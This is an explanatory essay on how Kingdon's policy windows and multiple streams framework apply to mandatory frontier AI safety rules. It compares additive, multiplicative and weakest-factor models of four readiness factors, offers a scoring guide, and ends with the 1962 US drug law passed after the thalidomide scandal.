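# Policy windows for mandatory frontier AI safety rules and how readiness factors combine

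## How policy windows open and close

A policy window is a short period in which a proposal has an unusually good chance of becoming law. The American political scientist John Kingdon introduced the term to explain why a government takes up an idea after passing it over for years. His question now applies to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A small number of developers build these models, and many binding rules for them have been proposed, but fewer have become law.

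Four readiness factors affect whether a policy window for mandatory frontier AI safety rules ends in law. Scientific verification is independent confirmation that a claimed capability or danger is real. Public concern is how many people worry about an issue and how high it ranks among their priorities (its salience). An available solution is a drafted rule that is technically workable and acceptable to enough of the people who must pass it. Political receptivity is the willingness of those who can pass or block a rule to let it through. How the four combine is an open question. A strong factor may make up for a weak one, or the weakest may limit the effect of the others.

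### What counts as a mandatory rule

A mandatory rule is a legal duty on developers that a public authority can enforce. A voluntary commitment may use the same words, but no authority can make the developer keep it. The usual kinds of mandatory rule are these:

- Disclosure: the developer must publish its safety plans or test results, or file them with a regulator.
- Incident reporting: the developer must tell an authority, within a fixed time, when a model has caused serious harm or come close to it.
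- Outside audit: an independent party checks whether the developer does what its own plans or the law require.
- Licensing: the developer needs official permission before it trains or releases a model above some threshold.
- Power to halt: an authority can order the developer to stop training a model, restrict it or withdraw it.

The list runs roughly from light to heavy rules, and one bill often combines several. They also differ in what must exist before they can work. A disclosure duty needs little more than a filing office and a fine. An audit duty needs qualified auditors and an auditing standard, and a licence needs an agency that can judge a model and defend its judgement in court. A policy window long enough for disclosure may therefore be too short for licensing.

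### Scarce attention and ambiguity

Kingdon's multiple streams framework is based on interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in the United States. It was published in 1984 in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (updated second edition, 2013). The framework starts from the premise that legislators have time for only a few of the many problems they could attend to.

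Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), in *Multiple streams analysis*, distinguish between two difficulties for policymakers. Uncertainty is a lack of complete information, while ambiguity means that the same problem can be understood in many ways. Research does much less to remove ambiguity. In their example, tobacco has been treated in politics over five decades as a source of jobs and tax revenue, as a harmful but legal product that people are free to use, and as an epidemic. Frontier models can likewise be seen as an export industry, a military asset, a consumer product or a hazard, and the prevailing view helps determine which committee or agency takes up the issue.

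Kingdon described policymaking as three streams (problems, policies and politics), each moving at its own speed. He rejected the textbook sequence in which an official spots a problem, civil servants draw up the options and the official picks the best one. He drew on the "garbage can" model of organisations, which Cohen, March and Olsen published in 1972. Cairney and Zahariadis quote its description of organisations as full of "solutions looking for issues to which they might be an answer".

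### The three streams

In the problem stream, a bad condition becomes a problem only when policymakers come to think that they should act on it. Indicators, which are regular measurements of a social condition, can persuade them, though the level matters less than the change. Cairney and Zahariadis point out that steady unemployment of 10 per cent is not news, whereas a jump from 6 to 10 per cent gets attention. Trends are hard to establish for frontier AI because they require at least two comparable readings, and both the models and the tests keep changing.

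Feedback on earlier policies also draws attention to problems, but it usually needs interpretation. When President Johnson's war on poverty disappointed, people could conclude that it had too little money, that poverty was too complex for government to tackle, or that government itself was the problem. Each interpretation put a different issue on the agenda.

*Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, an encyclopedia entry, defines focusing events as sudden, rare and harmful. Writers on AI often call such an event a warning shot, and they disagree about whether one would bring rules. The political scientist Thomas Birkland, who did much of the work on focusing events in general, studied natural disasters and industrial accidents in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998). He found that most such events change which issues dominate the agenda in their field. They can also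 mobilise interest groups, which then often try to expand the issue or contain it, so the event alone does not settle the outcome. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, airport security, national defence and civil liberties all competed for the same policy window.

Not every disaster opens a window. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026), a Brookings Institution report, draws on Birkland's work to suggest that much depends on whether the public already cares about the field, whether the causes and harms are clear, and whether organised groups are ready to use the moment. Kingdon similarly thought that an event holds attention when it reinforces a worry people already have. These findings may not carry over fully to AI, because the cases in Birkland's *After Disaster* are earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, whose damage is mostly physical. A software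 incident may cause no visible damage, and its cause may be disputed for a long time.

The policy stream is much slower. Researchers, congressional staff, budget officials and interest-group analysts circulate papers, hold hearings and draft bills, and each idea changes as others object to it. Kingdon called this "softening up". The ideas that survive tend to meet several tests, which Cairney and Zahariadis list from his book:

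- they would work if someone implemented them;
- they fit the values of the specialists in the field;
- their costs are tolerable;
- the public, or an important part of it, can accept them;
- elected decision-makers have a reasonable chance of being receptive.

All this takes years, and attention to a problem seldom lasts that long, so advocates have to prepare a solution before anyone asks for it. Attention may also rise and stay high only when policymakers know that a solution exists, so the lack of a draft can keep the problem off the agenda. Zhu's 2008 study of China, which Cairney and Zahariadis discuss, offers an exception to the rule about workable ideas. It describes proposals that benefited from being technically infeasible, because the bureaucracy could not handle them routinely and higher levels of government had to step in.

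The politics stream consists of the national mood, the balance of organised interests, and turnover in office. Mood is the hardest of these to define. Kingdon insisted that it means more than public opinion and described it as the climate of opinion as politicians and other insiders perceive it, though they can be wrong. Zahariadis treats it as collective emotion and holds that it mainly blocks options and seldom enables them. Turnover is easier to observe, and in many cases only a change of government, or of the balance of power in Congress, gives policymakers a motive to act.

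How to gauge receptivity depends on the constitution. In Britain, one party usually controls both the executive and Parliament, so the governing party's ideology is a fair first measure. In the United States, the president, each chamber of Congress, and the interest groups with access to all of them need separate attention. Each is a potential veto point, a stage at which one actor or body can stop a proposal.

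### Coupling, and why windows close

A policy entrepreneur has to join the streams, which is called coupling. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, describe policy entrepreneurs as individuals who invest considerable time, energy and resources to promote change. During an open window, the entrepreneur shows policymakers that a favoured proposal addresses a problem they already recognise. Hemesath (2025), in *The Role of Uncertainty in the Policy Process*, also describes coupling that starts from politics, in which the entrepreneur uses a political moment, such as a new government, to sell an existing proposal.

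Kingdon compared policy entrepreneurs to surfers waiting for a big wave, which implies that their success depends mostly on conditions they don't control. Persistence still matters because most attempts fail, and access to people in power matters too. In smaller political systems, one person can do nearly everything. Cairney and Zahariadis cite Dudley's account of London's congestion charge, in which the mayor helped define the problem, promoted a well-established solution and was himself part of the politics stream.

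With AI, some of the best-placed policy entrepreneurs are companies that the rules would bind. Khanal and colleagues (2025), whose work Signé reviews, call the largest technology firms "super policy entrepreneurs". These firms can push some AI issues forward at the expense of others, present their own platforms as the solution, and pay for lobbying and research. They have less need to wait for a policy window to open, and no particular reason to favour a binding rule.

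Some windows are predictable, such as those that open with annual budgets and scheduled elections, so advocates can plan for them. Others follow a catastrophe or a scandal, and nobody knows in advance how long they will last. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Change*, Zohlnhöfer writes that windows usually open when policymakers come to see a problem as immediately important, or when politics changes through a new government, a shift in public opinion or a change in the party system.

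Many policy windows open, but most close before anyone can use them. The most common reason is that attention moves to another problem. Sometimes policymakers do not feel ready, or the people pushing the issue have something more pressing to do. Cairney and Zahariadis note that when a major American bill looks likely to pass, others rush to attach their own pet solutions to it. These additions can bring allies but also new objections. A half-measure may also close a window. In the garbage can model, policymakers may mostly want to look busy and decisive, and an announcement without legal force may satisfy them.

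### From the agenda to the statute book

Kingdon wrote mainly about agenda-setting, or how an issue comes to get serious attention. Many issues get that far but never become law, so later scholars split the process in two. In *Straightening the three streams*, Herweg, Huß and Zohlnhöfer (2015) added a second coupling to analyse the decision itself. In an agenda window, policy entrepreneurs join a problem to a proposal. In the later decision window, or adoption window, the main task is finding a majority, so party numbers and vetoes matter.

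Øvald's 2024 revision widens the gap between the two. She argues that the agenda window often produces only a policy commitment, a promise to act, while the proposal is still unfinished. If the commitment is fully worked out, what follows depends mostly on politics, but if it is vague, newcomers to the process can redefine the problem and redesign the solution, so all three streams come into play again. A minister's promise of an AI bill is therefore much weaker evidence that a law is coming than a finished text would be.

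Participation also narrows between raising an issue and approving a proposal. Howlett and colleagues compare the process to an hourglass, in which many people can help to raise an issue, fewer shape the proposal, and only elected officials, or those acting under their authority, approve it. A campaign that succeeded by mobilising large numbers of people may have less influence when the proposal comes up for approval, because only a handful of people hold the votes.

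Signé tries to explain why some ideas cross this gap and others do not. He lists familiar obstacles, including limited time, competing demands, political disagreement and outside shocks, and warns that strong recognition of a problem produces commitments that may never become policy. He advises finding out which stream is strong and using it to build up the others. For instance, evidence of harm creates demand for a solution, and a successful pilot project makes a neglected problem visible. When advocates meet resistance in one forum, they can take the issue to another, such as from the national legislature to a state or a court, which political scientists call venue shopping.

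The advice is sensible, but Signé draws it from a literature review and does not test it against outcomes. His examples are invented, such as a city with rising pedestrian deaths and an indifferent council. If strength in one stream can build up another, as his guide suggests, a factor that is weak at the start of a campaign need not still be weak at the vote. This does not imply that a law can pass while the factor stays weak.

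### Where the four readiness factors fit

The four factors do not line up one-to-one with the three streams.

| Readiness factor | Place in Kingdon's framework | What tends to raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific verification | Problem stream | Repeated measurements that outsiders confirm; clear findings on what caused an event |
| Public concern | Problem stream and politics stream | A focusing event; a shift in the national mood |
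| Available solution | Policy stream | Years of softening up; low cost; fit with existing law |
| Political receptivity | Politics stream | Turnover in office; muted opposition; a party that treats the issue as its own |

Public concern falls into two of Kingdon's streams. He put the national mood in the politics stream, while the events and stories that worry people belong in the problem stream. If a poll finds widespread worry about AI but legislators feel no pressure from it, the national mood has not shifted by Kingdon's definition. Khan and colleagues (2025) would resolve this difficulty by adding a fourth, "social" stream for media, public opinion and social movements, which continuously shapes the other three.

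Some direct evidence on AI comes from Schiff (2024), as reported by Signé, which examined whether attention to AI on social media influences the agenda of Congress. In general, social media attention does lead policymakers' attention. When Schiff separated the subjects, however, the influence held for the economic side of AI but not for its ethics, even though policymakers were paying more attention to ethics over the period. Schiff studied attention rather than votes, but the result suggests that the content of public concern matters as well as the amount.

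Of the four factors, scientific verification has the least secure place in Kingdon's framework. It helps advocates make their case, but the framework does not require it. Kingdon did not think that attention follows any objective measure of importance. On his account, a persuasive story can put an unconfirmed danger on the agenda, and a well-confirmed danger can fail to reach it.

The available solution and political receptivity also overlap, since one of Kingdon's tests for a surviving idea is whether elected officials might accept it. Legislators may reject a bill because it is a poor solution or because the majority is hostile to a good one, and it is impossible to know which from the vote alone. None of the four factors covers the entrepreneur. All four could be strong and the window could still close because nobody had the skill and access to join them.

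### A metaphor or a theory

The main criticism of the framework is that it is a loose metaphor that each author applies differently. Jones and colleagues (2016) reviewed 311 articles that applied it, most of them published after 2000. They found that analysts share a vocabulary but "do not all share the same definition of concepts" (quoted in DeLeo and colleagues), and that most references to Kingdon were superficial.

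The concept of policy windows drew particular criticism. Paul Sabatier, a theorist of the policy process, complained in 2007 that windows seem to appear from nowhere in arguments made after the fact. The complaint has merit, because if an analyst infers that a window was open only from the fact that a law passed, the window can't explain why it passed.

Kingdon's successors responded with explicit hypotheses. Cairney and Zahariadis offer five, including that policymakers are more receptive to proposals that fit the national mood and face muted opposition from powerful groups. Herweg, Huß and Zohlnhöfer derived falsifiable hypotheses for parliamentary systems, covering decisions as well as agendas. In *Methods and Best Practices in Multiple Streams Applications*, Herweg, Zahariadis and Zohlnhöfer summarize the core of the framework as the claim that agenda change becomes more likely if a window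 opens, the streams are ready for coupling, and a policy entrepreneur promotes the change.

This is an improvement because a researcher can now check for each condition before looking at the outcome. DeLeo and colleagues counted 334 applications of the framework from 2014 to 2022, with the annual number rising from 19 to 59, but these figures measure its popularity, not its accuracy. The hypotheses are still probabilistic, so a single case can hardly refute them. A fair test has to include windows that closed without a law, because a study that collects only successes will always find all the streams in place.

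The wording also leaves some doubt about how the conditions combine. DeLeo and colleagues write that the streams need to be coupled for an issue to reach the agenda, which suggests that each one is necessary. A statement that chances improve when conditions are favourable is weaker, and would allow one strong condition to compensate for a poor one.

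## Additive, multiplicative and weakest-factor models of readiness

If strength in one of the four factors can make up for weakness in another, one more good test report may be enough for a campaign to get a law through a hostile legislature, but if each factor is necessary, another report or opinion poll would not help. Three simple formulas make this disagreement precise. Each combines scores from 0 to 1 for the four factors into a single figure, R, for overall readiness.

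- Additive model: R = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄, a weighted sum. The x's are the scores for scientific verification, public concern, available solution and political receptivity, and the w's are weights that sum to 1. With equal weights, R is the ordinary mean.
- Multiplicative model: R = x₁^w₁ × x₂^w₂ × x₃^w₃ × x₄^w₄, a weighted product in which each weight is an exponent. If every exponent is 1, R is the plain product of the scores.
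- Weakest-factor model: R = min(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄), the lowest of the scores.

Under the additive model, a gain in one factor can offset a loss in another at a rate set by the weights. With equal weights, a 0.1 rise in public concern makes up for a 0.1 fall in political receptivity, whether receptivity falls from 0.9 to 0.8 or from 0.1 to 0. The multiplicative model also allows some compensation, since scores of 0.5 and 0.5 have the same product as scores of 0.25 and 1. But in an unweighted product, each halving of one factor requires a doubling of another, which soon reaches the maximum score of 1. If any factor is zero, the product is zero whatever the other scores are. The weakest-factor model allows no compensation at any level.

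Each formula resembles something that can happen in a legislature. In the additive model, a strong factor can make up for a weak one, just as a disaster may frighten members into passing a badly drafted bill. In the multiplicative model, factors amplify each other, just as public concern helps an advocate more when a bill is already written. In the weakest-factor model, the lowest factor limits readiness, just as a committee chair who refuses to schedule a vote can stop a bill that has everything else in its favour.

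Choosing the weights also takes judgement. Someone who thinks that legislators rarely read test reports can give scientific verification a small weight, or remove it with a weight of zero. The weakest-factor model has no weights, so a score of 0.3 for public concern limits readiness as much as a score of 0.3 for political receptivity.

### Where effort pays

Two invented countries show how much a readiness score depends on the choice of formula. For simplicity, each has three equally weighted factors. Country A is strong on two and very weak on the third, while country B is middling on all three.

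| Model | Country A (0.9, 0.9, 0.1) | Country B (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | Country A with its weakest factor at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive (mean) | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Multiplicative (plain product) | 0.081 | 0.125 | 0.162 |
| Weakest-factor (minimum) | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

A scores higher than B on the mean but lower on the product and the minimum. When A's weakest factor rises from 0.1 to 0.2, its mean rises by only 0.03, but its product doubles and overtakes B's. A's minimum also doubles but remains far below B's.

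The choice of model affects how a campaign should spend its money. Under the additive model with equal weights, a gain of 0.1 in any factor raises readiness by the same amount, so the campaign should work on whichever factor is cheapest to move. Under the multiplicative model, a gain of 0.1 in A's weak factor adds 0.081 to the product, while the same gain in a strong factor adds 0.009. The weak factor is therefore the better investment unless it costs more than nine times as much to move. Under the weakest-factor model, spending on A's strong factors does not raise readiness, and in country B, raising any one factor has no effect until the other two rise as well.

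The weakest factor is often also the hardest to improve. If political receptivity is the weakest and the next election is two years away, a campaign may do best to spend little, improve its draft and wait. The formulas can show which factor holds a proposal back, but because the factors affect one another, the best way to raise it may be to work on a different one. For example, a rise in public concern may be the only practical way to make a government more receptive.

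### Reading the product as a chain of probabilities

People also multiply numbers like these to estimate the chance that a law will pass. Suppose outside experts have a 0.8 chance of confirming a danger. If they do, legislative leaders have a 0.5 chance of bringing a bill to a vote, and if they bring it, the bill has a 0.3 chance of passing. The chance of all three is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.12. This calculation is valid because the second and third figures are conditional probabilities, which assume that every earlier step has happened.

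The usual mistake is to multiply unconditional probabilities when the factors affect one another. Suppose strong public concern has a 0.3 chance of arising within five years, and a receptive government also has a 0.3 chance. Multiplying them gives 0.09. But if concern makes governments receptive, the chance of a receptive government might be 0.8 once concern is strong, and the chance of having both is then 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. Multiplying the unconditional probabilities understates the chance by almost two thirds, and the error grows with each further factor treated this way. The method can also overstate the chance. If public alarm leads the affected companies to lobby harder, concern and receptivity may coincide less often than their separate probabilities would imply.

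A chain also covers only one route to a law. In the example, there is a 0.2 chance that experts fail to confirm the danger, and the legislature might still act. If it had a 0.05 chance of doing so, this second route would add 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01, raising the total from 0.12 to 0.13. The addition is small here, but the second route could be the main one where politicians often act on unconfirmed fears.

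A readiness score measures how ready a factor is, not the probability that a law will pass. A score of 0.5 for an available solution means that a draft is half-ready. Multiplying readiness scores gives an index for ranking cases, so a product of 0.12 does not mean a 12 per cent chance of a law.

### Thresholds and combinations

In a threshold model, readiness depends only on whether each factor reaches a required level. If every factor must reach 0.5, country B is ready and country A is not, and raising A's weak factor from 0.1 to 0.2 changes nothing. Gains above the threshold don't matter either, which is how this model differs from the minimum. Legislatures have literal thresholds of this kind. Most bills in the United States Senate need 60 votes to end debate, so a bill that goes from 45 supporters to 55 can still be blocked.

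Meuer, Ellersiek and colleagues, who evaluated advocacy by the charity Oxfam, describe qualitative comparative analysis (QCA) as a way to identify combinations of factors that together bring about change. There may be several such combinations, so researchers using QCA don't look for a single formula that fits every case. They begin with calibration, which means deciding how far each case belongs to a set, such as "countries with a workable draft".

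Next, the researcher draws up a truth table with a row for every combination of conditions. Four conditions that are each present or absent give 2⁴ = 16 rows. The researcher assigns each case to its row and checks which rows consistently go with the outcome. Boolean algebra then removes the conditions that make no difference. For instance, if countries with public concern, a workable draft and a receptive government passed laws both with and without scientific verification, verification would be removed from that combination.

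The results show which conditions are necessary for an outcome and which combinations of conditions are sufficient. A condition is necessary if the outcome never occurs without it, and a combination is sufficient if the outcome always follows it. In practice, researchers accept a few exceptions. They report consistency, which measures how reliably a combination leads to the outcome, and coverage, which measures how much of the outcome the combinations account for.

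When cases belong to sets by degree, QCA is closely related to the weakest-factor model, because a case's membership in a combination of conditions equals its lowest membership in any of them. If several combinations lead to the same outcome, the researcher takes the case's highest membership among those combinations. Suppose that either verification or concern is enough to establish a problem, but that every law needs a draft and a receptive government. A country scores 0.2 for verification, 0.9 for concern, and 0.8 for both the draft and the receptive government. Its minimum across all four factors is 0.2, but its membership in the combination without verification is 0.8. On this view, the weakest factor sets the limit only among the factors that a given combination requires.

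QCA also allows for causal asymmetry, meaning that the causes of failure may not be the opposite of the causes of success. For example, every combination that led to a law might include a receptive president, while most failed bills died in committee before any president had to take a position.

### What studies of many cases have found

Researchers have seldom tested the multiple streams framework on large numbers of cases. *Of barriers to entry for medium and large n multiple streams applications* (Engler and Herweg, 2017) attributes this to the difficulty of choosing outcomes and cases, measuring mostly figurative concepts, and finding a method that suits the theory. It describes these barriers as high but surmountable. None of the studies discussed below is about AI.

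Several studies use regression, which estimates how an outcome changes with each factor. In a purely additive model, each factor has the same effect whatever the others are. An interaction, in which the effect of one factor depends on the level of another, is evidence against that model.

Travis and Zahariadis (2002), in *A Multiple Streams Model of U.S. Foreign Aid Policy*, modeled how the United States allocates aid. Their model combined trade ties, socialist orientation and human need with the political ideologies of the administration and the Senate, and let these factors interact with adjustments to baseline funding. The factors had conditional effects on both economic and security-related aid, though external factors generally mattered more than domestic ones.

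Travis (2010), in *Problems, Politics, and Policy Streams*, applied a similar approach to aid for Africa over fiscal years 1982 to 2003. The importance of external factors in economic aid decisions changed when control of the presidency and Congress changed hands. The same level of need could therefore lead to different aid decisions under different parties. This interaction between problems and politics is much milder than a veto. Officials also adjust an existing aid budget every year and can always make small changes, whereas a bill on frontier AI either passes or fails, and there is no rule if nobody acts.

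The closest match to the idea that all the factors must be strong comes from environmental policy. In *Problems, Politics, and Policy Streams in Policy Implementation*, Fowler (2019) used ten years of data on toxic releases to study how American states carried out the Clean Air Act, the Clean Water Act and the main federal law on hazardous waste. Outputs differed only marginally when any one of the three streams (problems, politics and policy) was at its median, but differed substantively when all three rose to extreme levels.

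This finding may fit the minimum model better than the multiplicative one. If three factors start at 0.5 and two rise to 1, their product rises fourfold, from 0.125 to 0.5, while the minimum stays at 0.5. Fowler's marginal differences look more like the minimum, or like a threshold above the median. The comparison is loose because the median of Fowler's measures need not correspond to 0.5 on a readiness scale. If it corresponded to 0.1, the product would also stay small. The comparison is also limited because Fowler studied how states carried out laws that Congress had already passed.

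In *Using the Multiple Streams Framework to Connect Policy Adoption to Implementation*, Fowler (2022) studied 20 years of state-level environmental policy and estimated policymaking and implementation jointly, as separate but correlated processes. In both, the effect of politics depended on existing policies and problems.

A single factor can also dominate. DeLeo and Chow (2024), in *Testing the Multiple Streams Framework in US State Legislatures*, measured changes in attention to climate adaptation in Massachusetts, using reports from a news service that covers the state government in detail. They tested all three streams and found that the political stream, in particular the election of a Republican governor, drove most of the change. Equal weights would describe this case poorly. However, the study covers only one issue in one state, and it explains changes in the agenda, for which a strong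 push from one stream may be enough, rather than the passage of a law.

Advocacy campaigns provide the evidence from QCA. Shephard, Ellersiek and colleagues, in *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach in new political contexts*, compared 24 efforts by Oxfam and its local partners in 20 countries, using evaluations of work between 2003 and 2017. Fifteen of the cases had a change of policy as an outcome, and eight of those succeeded. The conditions in the analysis were not Kingdon's three streams. They were five features of the campaigns:

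- a prominent role for Oxfam itself, as opposed to its local partners;
- clear use of a policy window;
- work at more than one level of government;
- an insider strategy, which means cooperating with officials and politicians;
- an outsider strategy, such as protests or public criticism.

Every campaign that changed policy used some form of insider strategy, but an insider strategy was not enough by itself. Two combinations succeeded. In the first, local organisations used insider access and a policy window while working at several levels of government. In Bolivia, for example, the Fundación Jubileo won a law on social auditing by drawing on the new constitution of 2009 and its personal connections, including one with the Archbishop of La Paz. In the second, local organisations led a combination of insider and outsider strategies.

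The role of policy windows is less clear. Shephard and colleagues define the insider-outsider combination without a window but later say that both combinations used one. According to a summary from Teachers College, Columbia University, where Shephard was based, using a window was neither necessary nor sufficient.

These results rest on very few campaigns. Each combination covers two cases, and together they have a coverage of 0.56, which leaves much of the success unexplained. Five conditions produce 32 rows in the truth table, so 15 cases leave at least 17 rows empty. Every case also involved an organised advocate, so the comparison can't show what happens without one. It does support the idea that access to decision-makers is a requirement and that campaigns can meet the other requirements in different ways.

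Together, the regressions count against a purely additive model, because the effect of one factor repeatedly depended on the others. They are much less useful for distinguishing between multiplicative, weakest-factor and threshold models, since all three produce such interactions.

Hemesath raises a theoretical objection to the stricter models. Policymakers sometimes act without a worked-out solution, for instance after a focusing event. Hemesath proposes that they then fall back on "ad-hoc solutions" such as the precautionary principle, which means restricting a possible danger before it is fully proven. If so, a factor close to zero did not prevent action. A defender of the weakest-factor model could fairly reply that a simple ban needs little preparation, so a solution was available after all. But this reply makes the model almost impossible to refute, because any proposal that passes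 can count as having been available.

### Problems with the scores

Rankings by product depend on where zero lies on the scale. A score of 0 has to mean that a factor is completely absent, and it is doubtful whether any of the four factors has such a point. Suppose a second scorer thinks the first was too harsh and adds 0.2 to every score, so that the scale now runs to 1.2. Country A's scores become 1.1, 1.1 and 0.3, with a product of 0.363. Country B's scores all become 0.7, with a product of 0.343. Country A now ranks above Country B, although nothing in either country has changed. The rankings by mean and by minimum stay the same.

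If readiness is simply the product of its factors, zero public concern would make a law impossible. Yet legislatures regularly pass technical rules that few people outside the field have heard of. Either public concern never quite reaches zero, or it should not be one of the factors multiplied for that kind of law.

The product also depends on the number of factors. Four factors at 0.8 have a mean of 0.8 but a plain product of 0.41, and a fifth at 0.8 would lower the product further. Using exponents that sum to 1 removes this effect. With four equally weighted factors, each exponent is one quarter, and R is again 0.8.

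A multiplicative model also becomes additive when expressed in logarithms: log R = w₁ log x₁ + w₂ log x₂ + w₃ log x₃ + w₄ log x₄. Whether factors "add" or "multiply" therefore depends partly on the scale used to measure them. DeLeo and Chow, for example, used negative binomial regression, a method for counts that normally models the logarithm of the expected count, so effects on the expected count multiply even if the researcher includes no interaction terms.

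The minimum is more robust here because any rescaling that preserves order and applies equally to every factor leaves the ranking of cases unchanged. It does require scores to be comparable across factors, so that 0.25 for verification is as serious an obstacle as 0.25 for receptivity. Asking whether one factor can be so low that no strength elsewhere makes up for it is more useful than asking whether to add or multiply. A law that passed with a factor very near zero would be strong evidence against both the plain product and the minimum.

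Hindsight is probably the most serious problem. A scorer who knows that a bill failed tends to find that political receptivity was low, and one who knows that it passed tends to find the draft workable. The scores then partly reflect the outcome they are supposed to explain. This favours the weakest-factor model in particular, because almost every failed bill had some weakness that looks fatal afterwards. Scorers can reduce the bias by fixing their criteria in advance and using only evidence from before the decision, but they can't remove it if they already know how each case ended.

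### Worry and salience

The two parts of public concern, worry and salience, can change separately. A pollster who asks "Are you worried about AI?" measures worry, and many people who had not thought about the subject before will say yes. An open question such as "What is the most important problem facing the country?" is a better measure of salience because respondents have to weigh AI against prices, crime and health care. In a hypothetical country, 75 per cent of people might say yes to the closed question while 1 per cent name AI in the open one.

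A legislator has little to fear from that 75 per cent if hardly any of them would change their vote over AI. Their worry makes it safer to support a rule, because few voters will object, but it gives nobody a reason to act this year or to set aside another bill. A focusing event could raise salience for a few weeks while barely changing the level of worry, since most people were already worried. Worry without salience therefore gets at most 0.5 in the scoring guide.

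### A scoring guide for the four factors

| Factor | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific verification | Speculation or bare assertion | Evidence only from the developer or another interested party | Partial independent confirmation; experts dispute important points | Independent confirmation of the danger; doubts remain about its cause or size | Several independent bodies agree on the danger and its cause |
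| Public concern | Few people are aware of the issue or worried by it | A sizeable minority worries; salience is very low | A majority worries; salience is low | A majority worries; many people name the issue as a priority | A majority worries; the issue ranks among the top few priorities |
| Available solution | Calls for action without a proposal | Principles or an outline, but no legal text | A legal text with serious technical gaps or widely disputed terms | A complete and workable text; some needed supporters still want changes | A complete and workable text with terms that enough of those who must pass it accept |
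| Political receptivity | Someone with an unavoidable veto rejects any binding rule | Someone with a veto is opposed, but others could persuade, outvote or bypass them | Those with vetoes are undecided or divided | Most of those with vetoes are favourable; none is firmly opposed | Everyone whose consent is necessary has shown willingness |

Scores describe the situation just before the decision. Suitable evidence includes published tests, polls, bill texts, committee votes and public statements from before then. The final vote does not count as evidence of receptivity.

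Each score also applies to a particular proposal. A government may be willing to make companies publish their safety plans but firmly oppose licensing, so a single score for its attitude to "AI regulation" would be misleading. The available solution also needs a separate score for each proposal.

A single objection could lower the scores for both available solution and political receptivity. Which score it should lower depends on whether the objector would accept a different draft. A senator's objection counts against the solution if the senator wants a higher threshold or a longer deadline, and against receptivity if the senator would reject any binding rule.

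The receptivity row already uses a weakest-factor rule, because a single unavoidable veto sets its score to 0 however many other people are in favour. This is appropriate for veto points, but it means that even an additive total includes one component in which support cannot offset a veto. Under equal weights, such a veto would still remove only a quarter of the possible total.

Shephard and colleagues used a similar scale for most of their conditions but left out 0.5. In QCA, a case at exactly 0.5 is no more in a set than out of it, so the researcher cannot assign it to a row of the truth table. Anyone analysing these scores with QCA will have to move each 0.5 up or down, and should report whether moving it the other way changes the results.

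## Drug testing law in 1962 and the ozone treaty in 1987

People often cite the American drug amendments of 1962 and the Montreal Protocol of 1987 as precedents in arguments about AI incidents. Both ended in binding rules, but the four readiness factors came in a different order in each. In 1962, Congress had a bill and doctors knew that the drug thalidomide caused birth defects before most Americans had heard of the danger. In 1987, governments agreed to halve their use of a family of industrial chemicals before scientists had proved that the chemicals were damaging the ozone layer.

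### A stalled bill and a drug scandal

Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, a company had to satisfy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe, but did not have to show that the drug worked. According to the FDA, a company could also start selling a drug if the agency did not act within 60 days, and the agency had no authority to enforce good manufacturing practice.

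Senator Estes Kefauver, who chaired the Senate's Subcommittee on Antitrust and Monopoly, began hearings on the drug industry in 1959. FDA historian John Swann writes in an agency account that Kefauver thought patients were paying too much and were being misled by extravagant advertising. Higby (2017), in *Remembering Pharmacy's Past*, describes the hearings as an inquiry into price fixing. Kefauver introduced a bill on truthful labelling and marketing, but he later said it was losing momentum in Congress by the summer of 1962.

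The Merrell company wanted to sell thalidomide, a new sedative, in the United States. Frances Kelsey, an FDA official, distrusted the company's safety data and kept asking for more, as the 1938 Act allowed. By late 1961 it was clear that the drug caused severe birth defects, and Merrell withdrew its application, as Global Health NOW recounts. In Europe, thousands of women who had taken the drug gave birth to children with deformities.

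Kefauver's bill still made little progress for the next half-year. In July 1962 he alerted the press to thalidomide's effects to revive the bill, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. Americans then learned that patients in their own country had already taken the drug. While its application was pending, the company had sent more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,200 doctors, who gave them to about 20,000 patients in clinical trials. At least 207 of those patients were pregnant, and 17 later reported that their babies had deformities.

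Neal Museum's *Drug Regulation in the United States Part II* (2024) credits Kelsey's refusal with winning public support for stronger regulation. Congress passed the amendments unanimously, and President Kennedy signed them on 10 October 1962, about three months after Kefauver went to the press.

Kefauver was a policy entrepreneur in Kingdon's sense because he linked a bill he had been promoting for other reasons to a problem that had suddenly become visible. The European disaster had little effect on American law for months, and that might not have changed without his press campaign.

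### A law wider than the disaster

The finished law looked quite different from an attack on high prices. Its main provisions, which FDA histories list, were these:

- A company had to show that a new drug was effective as well as safe, and the standard was "substantial evidence".
- The FDA had 180 days to decide on an application, and a company could no longer sell a drug without its approval.
- The FDA could set manufacturing standards and had to inspect factories regularly.
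- Companies had to report adverse reactions.
- Control of prescription drug advertising passed from the Federal Trade Commission to the FDA, and advertisements had to give accurate information about side effects.
- The FDA had to review the effectiveness of drugs that it had approved only for safety between 1938 and 1962.

The hearings were originally about drug prices, but the amendments addressed prices mainly through a provision to stop companies from selling generic drugs as expensive medicines under new trade names. According to RAPS's *FDA Marks Half Century of Regulation*, Kefauver saw an opening, and Congress then "cobbled together" the amendments.

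The proof-of-efficacy rule went beyond the problem with thalidomide, which was that the drug caused harm. The FDA had already kept it off the American market by using its existing power to refuse unsafe drugs. A trial showing that thalidomide helped people sleep would not have revealed what it did to a foetus. The scandal did expose the loose control of unapproved drugs, which a company could hand out to doctors by the million. The 1962 law tightened that control too, but its efficacy rule fits Kefauver's older complaint about misleading claims much better than it fits the scandal.

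The FDA connects thalidomide to the effectiveness requirement by arguing that no drug is truly safe unless it is also effective. This is a good argument, because even a small side effect is not worth risking if the drug does nothing. Thalidomide did not strengthen the argument, which was equally good in 1959, but it did put Congress in a hurry to pass drug legislation.

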